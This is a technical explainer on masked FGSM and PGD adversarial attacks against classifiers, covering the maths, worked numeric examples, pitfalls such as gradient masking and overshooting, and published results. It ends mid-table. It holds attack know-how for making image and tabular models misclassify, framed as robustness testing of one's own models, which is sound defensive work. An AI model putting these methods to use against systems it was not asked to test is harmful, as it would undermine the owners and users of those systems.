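# FGSM and PGD attacks with element masks: testing robustness to changes in chosen input features

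## What the attacks and the mask are

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways to find small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model err. Both use the model's gradients to determine whether to raise or lower each number in the input. Normally they can change every number, such as every pixel of a photograph or every column of a table row. An element mask is an array of zeros and ones, the same shape as the input, that lets the attack change a number only where the mask holds a 1. With a mask, a tester can check how accurate a traffic-sign classifier is when only one small patch of the image changes, or how accurate a fraud detector is when a criminal can edit the payment amount but not the account's age.

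### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an array of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. Each number in the input x is called an element. CIFAR-10, for example, is a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three colour values per pixel, so the number of elements, d, is 3,072. If the input is a row of a table, each element is the value in one column. A neural-network classifier typically computes a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest probability.

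The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on x when the right label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss over many examples, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

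The attacks need little computation because they use the input gradient, g, whose entries are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each element. If an entry is 3, raising that element by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. If it is −3, lowering the element by 0.01 does the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 3,072 entries in a single backward pass. The estimate is good only for small changes, since the gradient itself changes as the input moves. This explains much of the difference between the two attacks. FGSM takes one step along the sign of g, while PGD takes many small steps, recomputes g at each one, and moves the input back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside.

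An attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradient g exactly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the white-box setting and defines it as full knowledge of the machine-learning system. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but testers usually do because they are testing their own model. They use the white-box setting as a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

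### Perturbations, budgets and scores

An adversarial perturbation, δ, is a small change added to an input x to make the model err, and x + δ is called an adversarial example. NIST classifies this as an evasion attack because the attacker modifies inputs to a trained model rather than poisoning its training data. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the particular wrong label the attacker wants.

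"Small" needs a number, and the number is the budget, ε. It caps the size of δ in some norm, and the choice of norm matters a good deal:

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
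- The L0 norm is a count of the elements that change at all, however far they move.

Take a CIFAR-10 picture and shift all 3,072 elements by 8/255. The L∞ norm is about 0.03, the L2 norm about 1.74, the L0 norm 3,072. Now leave the picture alone except for one element, and push that from 0 to 1. All three norms equal 1. Measured by L∞, the single-element change is some thirty times larger, but by L2 it is the smaller of the two, and by L0 it is tiny. So a budget without its norm is close to meaningless. (Papers on images often count pixels for L0 instead of elements, which makes a factor of three in colour.)

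Two scores summarise an attack's results on a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes the intended error. If a model classifies 90% of inputs correctly before the attack, and an untargeted attack causes errors on 30% of those, robust accuracy is 63%.

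The meaning of "attacked inputs" varies, sometimes within a single paper. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) ran PGD on randomly chosen test images but ran a different attack on images that the classifier had classified correctly. Their classifier's clean accuracy was 89.95%, so it would misclassify about one in ten randomly chosen images without any attack. Including these images could matter a lot when an attack succeeds 15% of the time, but it hardly matters at 80%.

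Attacks can also be used to estimate the smallest budget ε at which some perturbation changes the prediction, but they give only an upper bound. If an attack succeeds at ε = 0.05, the smallest budget is at most 0.05. It could still be 0.04 or less even if the attack fails at 0.04, because a better attack might have succeeded.

### The masked problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a maximisation: among all perturbations in an allowed set, find the one with the highest loss. A mask leaves that description intact and shrinks the allowed set. Write m for the mask and mᵢ for its entry at element i. The problem is then to choose δ so as to

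maximise L(x + δ, y)

subject to three conditions:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, in the stated norm;
- every element of x + δ stays in its valid range, for instance 0 to 1;
- δᵢ = 0 wherever mᵢ = 0.

Elements with mask value 1 are free and the rest are frozen. There are k free elements out of d.

This example applies a masked attack to a six-pixel greyscale image, with an L∞ budget of 0.10 and four free elements. The proposed changes are what an unrestricted attack might try.

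| Element | x | m | Proposed change | Change that remains (δ) | x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the proposed change by the mask, element by element, sets the entries for elements 1 and 4 to zero. Element 3 changes by only half the proposed amount because the valid range ends at 1. The resulting change has an L∞ norm of 0.10, an L2 norm of about 0.18 and an L0 norm of 4.

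Recent attacks use this same arithmetic. *XSPA* (2026), an attack on models that handle images and text together, uses a mask shaped like a thick X along the image's two diagonals. It limits each change to the range from −ε to ε, multiplies by the mask, adds the result to the image and clips the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The restricted set also has uses outside attacks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) proposes PGD over the same kind of set during training, but to find the largest change in the input gradients rather than a wrong prediction.

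Any perturbation that a mask allows is also allowed without the mask, so at equal ε the true maximum of the loss under a mask can't exceed the true maximum without one. Similarly, letting the attacker change additional elements can't lower the true maximum. These results may not hold for the losses that FGSM and PGD reach, because both methods only approximate the true maximum. Finding it isn't guaranteed, since a neural network's loss can have many local maxima as the input varies.

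The same mask and ε can produce rather different tests under different norms. Under an L∞ budget, each free element can change by up to ε, however many others are frozen. Under an L2 budget, ε limits the L2 norm of the whole change, so each element can change less when several change at once. With ε = 0.2 and four free elements, an even split lets each change by 0.10, while a single free element could change by 0.2.

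The model still receives the frozen elements as input, and the gradient at a free element depends on their values. A masked attack on the sky in a photograph of a ship therefore tests changes to the sky only in combination with that particular ship.

The tester can fix the mask before the attack, or fix only the number of ones and let the optimisation place them. *Location Matters* (2026) uses the second approach to protect photographs of faces from image generators that someone might tune to reproduce a person. It requires exactly k ones in a mask over the pixels, adds an L∞ budget, and updates the mask and perturbation together. This is a sparse attack, which is a harder problem than attacking with a fixed mask because a zero-or-one choice has no useful derivative.

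### Why restrict an attack

Real attackers often control only part of the input. Someone with a sticker can alter only a patch of a road sign, and someone who tampers with one sensor on a vehicle leaves the others alone. Arvinte and colleagues imitated such a physical adversary with a mask that confined changes to a rectangle covering at most 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image. Masked PGD succeeded on 15.89% of attempts at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 25.55% at 16/255 and 62.77% at 64/255. It succeeded on 82.21% when pixels inside the rectangle could take any valid value. The last figure is arguably the relevant one for a sticker, which can be any colour and so isn't limited to small pixel changes.

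Other inputs are immutable, meaning that no attacker can change them. A loan applicant can pay off a card but cannot alter a date of birth, so an attack that succeeds by changing the date of birth relies on a change no applicant could make. Freezing that column with a mask prevents this, but a mask cannot enforce relationships between features. *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from network traffic records, where a change to a connection's duration requires a matching change to its rate. A mask can free both columns or freeze both, but keeping their values consistent requires a separate mechanism.

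Other testers have no particular attacker in mind and want to know which inputs matter. They let the attack change one feature or region at a time and compare how easily it changes the prediction. Yumlembam and colleagues took a similar approach when they tried to find how vulnerable each feature in their botnet detector was, but they used attacks other than FGSM and PGD and adjusted dependent features to match. If a model is easy to attack through a feature, it does not necessarily rely on that feature.

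The reason for using a mask should also determine the budget ε. Modelling a sticker calls for a large ε or no limit at all. If the aim is to compare columns of a table, the budgets need to be comparable across columns, which is difficult when one column is in euros and another is in years.

### How the methods developed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation, by L2 length, that would turn an image into a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixels in the valid range, and they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of barely altered pictures as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the computationally heavy general-purpose optimiser this search needed with a single signed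 step, FGSM. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an L∞ budget of 0.25. A physical test in 2016 passed adversarial images through a mobile-phone camera before they reached the classifier, and a large fraction still fooled it. A year later Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard tool for maximising the loss and trained networks against it, with robust accuracy above 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. All this work let the attacker change the whole image. Researchers started using masks for narrower problems such as patches, and wrote the multiplication by the mask into their own code. Captum, an open-source library for examining models built in the PyTorch framework, added an optional mask argument to its FGSM and PGD functions after an October 2022 pull request (a proposed change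 to the code). According to Captum's *Robustness* documentation page, the attack perturbs every element if the argument is omitted. The unmasked versions remain in everyday use. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), for example, defines its tests by them.

### Other things called masks

Element masks are most likely to be confused with gradient masking, which is a property of the model and has nothing to do with choosing input elements. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) takes the term from earlier work by Papernot and colleagues and applies it to a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples. The gradient may be tiny, noisy or wrong in direction, and a defender can cause this unknowingly (*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation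 Size*, 2018). The adversarial examples still exist, but FGSM and PGD fail to find them, so the model looks more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks.

A ballot classifier in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) shows how large the error can be. At an L∞ budget of 255/255, the attacker may replace the image with any other image, so robust accuracy ought to be zero, yet one iterative attack left it at 16%. Gradient masking can also occur in a test that uses an element mask. A masked attack may then fail because changing the free elements has too little effect on the model's output, or because the gradients at those elements are useless, and the success rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

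An element mask limits what the attacker may do to the input and leaves the model's computation unchanged. This makes it different from an attention mask, which alters the computation in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. An attention mask fixes which positions in a sequence may use information from which others. For instance, it can prevent a model that predicts the next word from using later words.

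Some defences also cover or blank out part of an image before classifying it, in the hope of covering an attacker's patch. The defender applies this kind of mask, and it removes the information it covers. Where an element mask is zero, the model still receives the original input values.

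## How FGSM perturbs only the chosen elements

FGSM approximates the loss as linear near the input. Under this approximation, an attacker can calculate the best perturbation without searching for it, and adding a mask takes one extra multiplication.

### The sign step and its mask

For a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all elements. The attacker can't change L(x, y), so the aim is to make g·δ as large as possible. Since an L∞ budget limits each element separately, the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. For the whole array this gives

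δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) holds +1, −1 or 0 for each element. The size of gᵢ has dropped out. An element with a gradient of 0.001 moves just as far as one with a gradient of 3, because under L∞ moving an extra element uses up none of the budget.

Freezing an element deletes its term from the sum and leaves the other terms alone, so the best choice for each free element is the same as before:

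δ = ε · m ⊙ sign(g)

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. The predicted increase in the loss is ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over the free elements.

The gradient g doesn't depend on the mask, so a tester can compute it once and predict the effect of any mask by adding up the relevant entries. If two masks don't overlap, their predicted increases add up to the prediction for both together. Each free element moves by ε or as far as its valid range permits, whichever is less, and this is still the best solution under the linear approximation. Yumlembam and colleagues describe an earlier attack on botnet detectors, Adv-Bot, that paired a mask with a sign step in this way to keep the altered traffic records coherent.

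### The L2 version

Since the elements share an L2 budget, the attacker should spend most of it where the gradient is largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ can't exceed the length of the masked gradient times the length of δ, and it reaches that limit only when the two point the same way. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · (m ⊙ g) / ‖m ⊙ g‖₂

and the predicted increase is ε times the Euclidean length of the masked gradient, ‖m ⊙ g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists the unmasked version under the name Fast Gradient L2.

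Whether the tester applies the mask before or after computing the step matters under L2 but not under L∞. Under L2, if the tester scales the full gradient to length ε and then applies the mask, the step is shorter than ε and the attack looks weaker than it is. Clipping to the valid range can also shorten the step, leaving unused allowance that could go to the other free elements.

### Aiming at a chosen label

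To aim at a wrong label t, the attacker uses the gradient of L(x, t) and reverses the sign:

δ = −ε · m ⊙ sign(∇L(x, t))

where ∇L(x, t) is the input gradient computed with t in place of the correct label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reads the unmasked formula as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for t. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, because moving away from one label means moving towards the other. With more classes they usually differ. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often used the class that the network considered least likely as the target, which has the convenience that the attack never needs the true label.

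### A model with four features

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can check all this by hand. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias to get a score called the logit. It predicts class 1 if the logit is positive and class 0 if it is negative. The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

Suppose a model has weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and a bias of −0.57, and its input is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2), where every feature must stay between 0 and 1. The logit is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.02 − 0.57 = 0.5, so the model gives the correct class, class 1, a probability of about 0.62.

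For this model and label, the input gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights, or roughly (−0.76, 0.38, −0.19, −0.04), where p is the probability of class 1. The signs are therefore (−1, +1, −1, −1). With ε = 0.2 and no mask, FGSM moves the input to (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0). The logit falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.72, to −0.22, so the prediction flips to class 0.

For any mask, the same sum over only the chosen elements' weights gives the result. The last two columns of the table give the budget at which the logit is exactly zero, so a slightly larger budget changes the prediction.

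| Free features | Logit at L∞ budget 0.2 | Prediction flips? | Smallest successful L∞ budget | Smallest successful L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.22 | yes | 0.139 | 0.218 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.10 | yes | 0.167 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.10 | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.18 | no | 0.32 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.48 | no | none | none |

Most entries in the L∞ column equal 0.5 divided by the sum of the absolute weights of the free features, for example 0.5/3.6 = 0.139. For the mask that frees features 2, 3 and 4, this formula would give 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125, but feature 4 starts at 0.2 and can't go below 0. It can lower the logit by only 0.02, so features 2 and 3 have to lower it by the other 0.48, which takes a budget of 0.48/1.5 = 0.32. If only feature 4 is free, the logit can't fall below 0.48, so no budget is large enough to bring it to 0.

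In the L2 column, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the free weights. Freezing features 2, 3 and 4 raises the smallest L∞ budget by 80%, from 0.139 to 0.25, but raises the smallest L2 budget by only 15%, because the L2 attack was already changing mostly feature 1. Before any features are frozen, the L2 attack at its smallest successful budget moves feature 1 by 0.19 and feature 4 by less than 0.01, whereas the L∞ attack moves them equally. How much the other three features help the attacker therefore depends heavily on the norm.

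Masking an L2 step after scaling it can also make the attack fail on this model. With only feature 1 free and ε = 0.26, masking the gradient before scaling it brings the logit to −0.02, and the attack succeeds. Scaling the full gradient first and masking afterwards moves feature 1 by only 0.227, which leaves the logit at about 0.05.

These budgets are exact because the logit is a linear function of the input. The loss is not linear, so the first-order formula only approximates its change. At ε = 0.2 without a mask, the formula predicts a rise of 0.27, but the loss rises by 0.34. This error doesn't affect which perturbation is best, because the loss always rises when the logit falls.

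### The original tests

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at FGSM by analyzing linear models. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude a, a sign step of size ε changes its output by εan. This change grows with n while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε, so in an image with thousands of elements, many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. They hypothesized that neural networks are linear enough for the same method to work on them. With a mask, the number of free elements k replaces n, which makes masks of different sizes hard to compare.

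The first test used logistic regression on MNIST images of threes and sevens, a case where FGSM is provably the most damaging perturbation. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits at the same budget, a shallow softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deeper network mentioned earlier, with the 89.4% error rate, was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Its average confidence on the images it misclassified was higher, at 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 had an error rate of 87.15%.

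The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, about eight times the 8/255 that is common for colour photographs. The justification was that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still easily read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.1 is harder to compare with later work because preprocessing left the images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 isn't a tenth of the pixel range.

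The best-known demonstration used a much smaller change. GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The paper also reports that training a maxout network on FGSM examples cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same L∞ size had little effect. The error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% after training with random changes of plus or minus ε, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The direction of the change matters more than its size, since random noise raises some terms of g·δ and lowers others, and they mostly cancel.

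*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether FGSM works because networks are nearly linear, using networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, although the linear explanation implies they should lie on the same one. The path between them was also significantly less linear than paths in random directions. FGSM can still work without near-linearity, as long as the signs of the more influential gradient entries stay mostly right along the step.

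### Where a single step fails

Sometimes they don't stay right. Consider two free elements whose changes affect the loss by

0.1δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂

Both gradient entries are 0.1 at the starting point, so FGSM with ε = 0.2 raises both elements by 0.2. The first two terms of the loss add 0.04 and the third subtracts 0.08, so the loss falls by 0.04. The best perturbation raises one element and lowers the other, which increases the loss by 0.08. If the second element is frozen, FGSM raises only the first, and the loss increases by 0.02. The masked attack therefore beats the unmasked one, even though the unmasked attacker has more options. A tester who sees this in real results should suspect curvature before concluding anything about the frozen elements.

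At a fixed L∞ budget, masks make the straight-line approximation safer because fewer elements move. But masked tests often use larger budgets, which can move the image farther than an unmasked attack with a smaller budget. For example, an 8-by-8-pixel square of a CIFAR-10 image has 192 elements. Changing only those elements by 64/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 3.48, twice as far as changing every element of the image by 8/255.

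Training can also create misleading curvature. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked two Inception v3 image classifiers, one trained normally and one trained on one-step adversarial examples. They ran one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with an L∞ budget of 16/256. The normally trained classifier misclassified 69.6% of the attacked pictures. The adversarially trained one misclassified 26.6%, barely more than its 22.0% on unaltered pictures, so it looked almost immune. They then changed the attack to use half the budget on a random step, compute the gradient at the new point, and use the rest on a step based on that gradient. The adversarially trained classifier's error rate rose to 64.8%, although the attack had the same total budget and still computed only one gradient.

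Two gradient steps without the random start reached only 58.3%, so for this model the gradient at the original picture was worse than a random direction. The average gradient there was larger than in the ordinary model (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss was not flat, but the gradient pointed the wrong way. This is the gradient masking described earlier, and it develops during training. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM and PGD raise the loss by about the same amount in the early stages and by different amounts later. A masked version of the random-start attack has to confine the random step, as well as the gradient step, to the free elements.

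FGSM results can also be misleading when the model was trained on FGSM examples, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The sign step uses the correct label and is so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Their network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. They recommend computing the step from the model's predicted label instead, which works equally well with a mask.

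Overshooting occurs when the step crosses a region of high loss and comes out on the other side. Kurakin and colleagues' results show it for an ordinarily trained Inception v3, which classified 78.4% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Under a one-step attack towards the least likely class, accuracy was 30.8% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. A larger budget can't make a model safer, because the attacker need not use all of it. Repeating small steps towards the same class reduced accuracy to 0.7% at the largest budget. A partial remedy that takes less computation is to compute the gradient once, try several step lengths up to ε, and count the attack as successful if any of them changes the prediction.

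Saturated outputs are more of a numerical problem. In the four-feature model, the gradient carries the factor 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. This is harmless in exact arithmetic because the signs survive, but Captum's FGSM code leaves an element unchanged if its gradient is 10⁻⁶ or smaller in absolute value, unless the tester changes that threshold. Multiplying all the weights and the bias of the four-feature model by 30 changes neither the predictions nor the smallest successful budgets in the table, but it reduces the gradient for feature 4 to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, so that feature no longer moves. Multiplying by 40 puts all four gradients below the threshold. The attack then returns the input unchanged under any mask, and the model looks perfectly robust. This problem appears first with masks that free only weakly weighted elements. Computing the gradient from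 the logit avoids it because the logit doesn't flatten out.

On ordinary models, FGSM's single step can miss many of the errors that PGD finds. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked two neural networks that classify network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of intrusion. The attacks could change all 30 input features. Both networks were over 99% accurate on clean data. At an L∞ budget of 0.1 standard deviations, FGSM reduced their accuracy to 49.5% and 51.3%, while PGD with 40 steps, started from the same unaltered inputs, reduced it to 28.7% and 29.6%. At a tenth of that budget, the first network kept 95.5% accuracy under FGSM and 85.4% under PGD. FGSM can quickly show that a model is fragile, but high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, with or without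 a mask.

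## How PGD repeats the step and stays inside the mask

PGD computes a new gradient after each short step, so a later step can reverse one that went too far. Adding a mask changes only the starting point and the step.

### The algorithm line by line

Write δᵗ for the perturbation after t steps, α for the step size and N for the number of steps. Under an L∞ budget ε, masked PGD works like this:

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each element, multiply by the mask, and clip the altered input to its valid range. The result is δ⁰.
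2. Compute the gradient gᵗ of the loss at the current point, x + δᵗ.
3. Take a masked step: p = δᵗ + α · m ⊙ sign(gᵗ).
4. Project onto the budget by clipping every element of p to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip x + p to the valid range. The change that remains is δᵗ⁺¹.
6. Run the model on x + δᵗ⁺¹ and keep this perturbation if it is the best so far.
7. Return to line 2 until N steps are done.

The random start helps because the gradient at the original input can be misleading, as it was for the adversarially trained Inception v3. Under L2, if a tester draws a random point from a ball over all d elements and then applies the mask, the mask removes the perturbation on the frozen elements and with it most of the perturbation's length. The remaining length is roughly ε√(k/d), which is a quarter of ε for an 8-by-8 square of a CIFAR-10 image. Drawing from a ball over only the k free elements avoids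 this.

Line 6 should check the prediction as well as the loss, because the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. With ten classes, a model can be right while giving the correct label a probability of only 0.2, as long as no other label gets more, and the loss is then 1.6. At another point, it may give the correct label 0.45 and a different one 0.5, which makes the prediction wrong but the loss only 0.8. An attack that kept only the highest-loss point would discard this misclassified one. One misclassified point is enough to count against robust accuracy, so the attack can stop as soon as it finds one. Captum's PGD function follows lines 1 to 5 in this order but returns the last point it reaches, even if an earlier one was misclassified.

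### Why the projection is simple

Projection means finding the nearest allowed point, which can be a hard problem in itself. Here it is easy. Let p be the point after a step and q any allowed perturbation. The squared distance between them is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all elements. Since q is zero at every frozen element, the frozen part of that sum is the same for every q, and only the free elements determine which q is nearest. The tester can therefore set the frozen elements to zero and project the free ones as if they were the whole input:

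- Under L∞, clip each free element to the range from −ε to ε.
- Under L2, compute the length of the free part. If it exceeds ε, multiply every free element by ε divided by that length.

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) run PGD on chosen subsets of features this way, setting all other coordinates of the perturbation to zero at each step. If the step is already masked, as in line 3, the frozen elements stay at zero and need no reset.

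Each free element must also stay within the valid range. Under L∞, this means it has to lie in two overlapping intervals, and clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest point in both. Under L2, rescaling and then clipping gives an allowed point that may not be the nearest. Suppose two free elements start at 0.9 and 0.5, the range ends at 1, ε is 0.5, and the proposed change is (0.6, 0.3). Its length is 0.67, so rescaling gives about (0.45, 0.22), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.22). The nearest allowed change is (0.1, 0.3), which has length 0.32 and needs no rescaling. Later steps can make up the difference, so this matters less for PGD than for a one-step attack.

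The budget ε limits the total change from the original input, however many steps PGD takes. As written, Arvinte and colleagues' formula for masked PGD applies this limit only to the newest step, so a hundred steps could add up to far more than ε. Their text describes the usual rule, which projects the perturbation when its norm exceeds ε, so the formula probably contains a notation error, which could easily be copied into code.

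### A score that curves

One free element is enough to show why repeating the step helps. Suppose that a model's score is

0.3 − 2δ₁ + 2.5δ₁² − 0.5δ₂

and that the model errs when the score is below 0. The L∞ budget is 1, only δ₁ is free, and the valid range is wide enough to ignore. The attack tries to lower the score, which amounts to raising a loss equal to minus the score.

The slope in δ₁ is −2 + 5δ₁. At the original input it is −2, so FGSM raises δ₁ by the whole budget, to 1. The score there is 0.8, and the model is further from an error than when the attack began. PGD with a step of 0.25, started from the original input, does better:

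| Step | δ₁ before | Slope there | δ₁ after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.044 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.25 | −0.044 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.075 |

The score is negative for δ₁ between 0.2 and 0.6, with a minimum of −0.1 at δ₁ = 0.4. FGSM steps over this region. PGD enters it on the first step and then alternates between 0.25 and 0.50 for as long as it runs, because steps of 0.25 can't land on 0.4.

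Both points here are errors, so keeping the best point instead of the last one affects only the score. With a step of 0.5, it can also change whether the attack is recorded as a success. PGD then alternates between 0.5, which is an error, and 0, which is the original input. If it runs an even number of steps and returns the last point, the tester gets the original input back and records a failed attack, even though PGD had already found an error at 0.5.

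Without the mask, both attacks would also raise δ₂ to 1 and lower the score by another 0.5. FGSM would still fail, with a score of 0.3, while PGD would reach −0.575.

### Step size, step count and restarts

Under L∞, N steps of size α can move an element by at most Nα. A random start can place an element at the wrong end of its allowed interval, which is 2ε wide, so Nα should be at least 2ε. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with 20 and with 100 steps of ε/10 at ε = 8/255, and the 20 steps add up to exactly 2ε. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses steps of 2/255, or ε/4, at the same ε.

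Long steps explore more of the allowed set but bounce around a maximum, as in the example, while short steps settle closer to a maximum, which may be a poor one near the start. Running more iterations doesn't fix either problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off below what a better step-size schedule could reach. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

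Testers usually deal with poor maxima by running the attack from several random points, applying the mask to each one. They count an input as misclassified if any run succeeds. Twenty restarts take about twenty times the computation of a single run, or less if the tester drops inputs that have already been misclassified.

### Where the mask goes

As with FGSM, the tester has to mask the gradient before normalising it in an L2 attack. With a gradient of (3, 4), a mask of (1, 0) and an intended step length of 1, normalising first shortens the step to 0.6, while masking first keeps it at 1.

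FGSM cannot recover the lost step length, but PGD can if it takes enough further steps. Suppose the mask frees an 8-by-8 square of a CIFAR-10 image and the gradient is spread evenly over all the elements. Normalising the gradient before masking it shrinks every step to a quarter of its intended length. Ten steps of ε/4 should cover up to 2.5ε, but the shrunken steps cover at most 0.625ε, so an attack started from the original input never reaches the edge of its budget. The tester would notice this only by measuring the length of the perturbation.

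If the step was not masked, the mask should also be applied before an L2 projection. Suppose only the first entry may change, the proposed perturbation is (3, 4), and ε is 1. Rescaling before zeroing the second entry gives (0.6, 0) instead of the nearest allowed point, (1, 0).

For L∞ FGSM, multiplying the saved perturbation from one unmasked attack by any mask gives exactly the masked attack, because the only gradient comes from the original input. Doing the same with PGD gives a different result, because every gradient after the first comes from a point where the elements that should have been frozen have also moved.

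The curved loss from the previous section, 0.1δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂ with ε = 0.2, shows how the shortcut can fail. Starting from (0, 0.1), unmasked PGD lowers the first element and raises the second until the perturbation is (−0.2, 0.2), which adds 0.08 to the loss. Zeroing the second element leaves (−0.2, 0), which lowers the loss by 0.02, because lowering the first element raises the loss only when the second is large enough. Masked PGD with only the first element free moves that element to 0.2 instead and raises the loss by 0.02.

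It is less clear how much this matters on real images. In *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) generated adversarial examples for a VGG16 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, deleted randomly chosen parts of each finished perturbation, and added the rest back to the clean image. For most of the attacks they tried, accuracy didn't improve much until they had deleted at least 60% of the perturbation. The exception was the Carlini and Wagner attack, which lost its effect sooner, possibly because its changes depend more on one another.

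So finished perturbations are quite redundant, and a mask that freezes a random third of the elements might barely weaken one. This only weakly supports the shortcut, though, because random deletion leaves changes all over the image, while a mask for a sticker keeps one small block. Xu and colleagues also didn't rerun the attacks with the deleted elements frozen from the start, so their experiment can't measure how much a masked attack would gain. If a cut-down perturbation fools the model, the error is genuine, because the perturbation stays within the mask and the budget. If it fails, the tester should run masked PGD before drawing a conclusion.

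### The tests that made PGD standard

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and then attacked them with longer PGD runs. They used a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01 on MNIST, and a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
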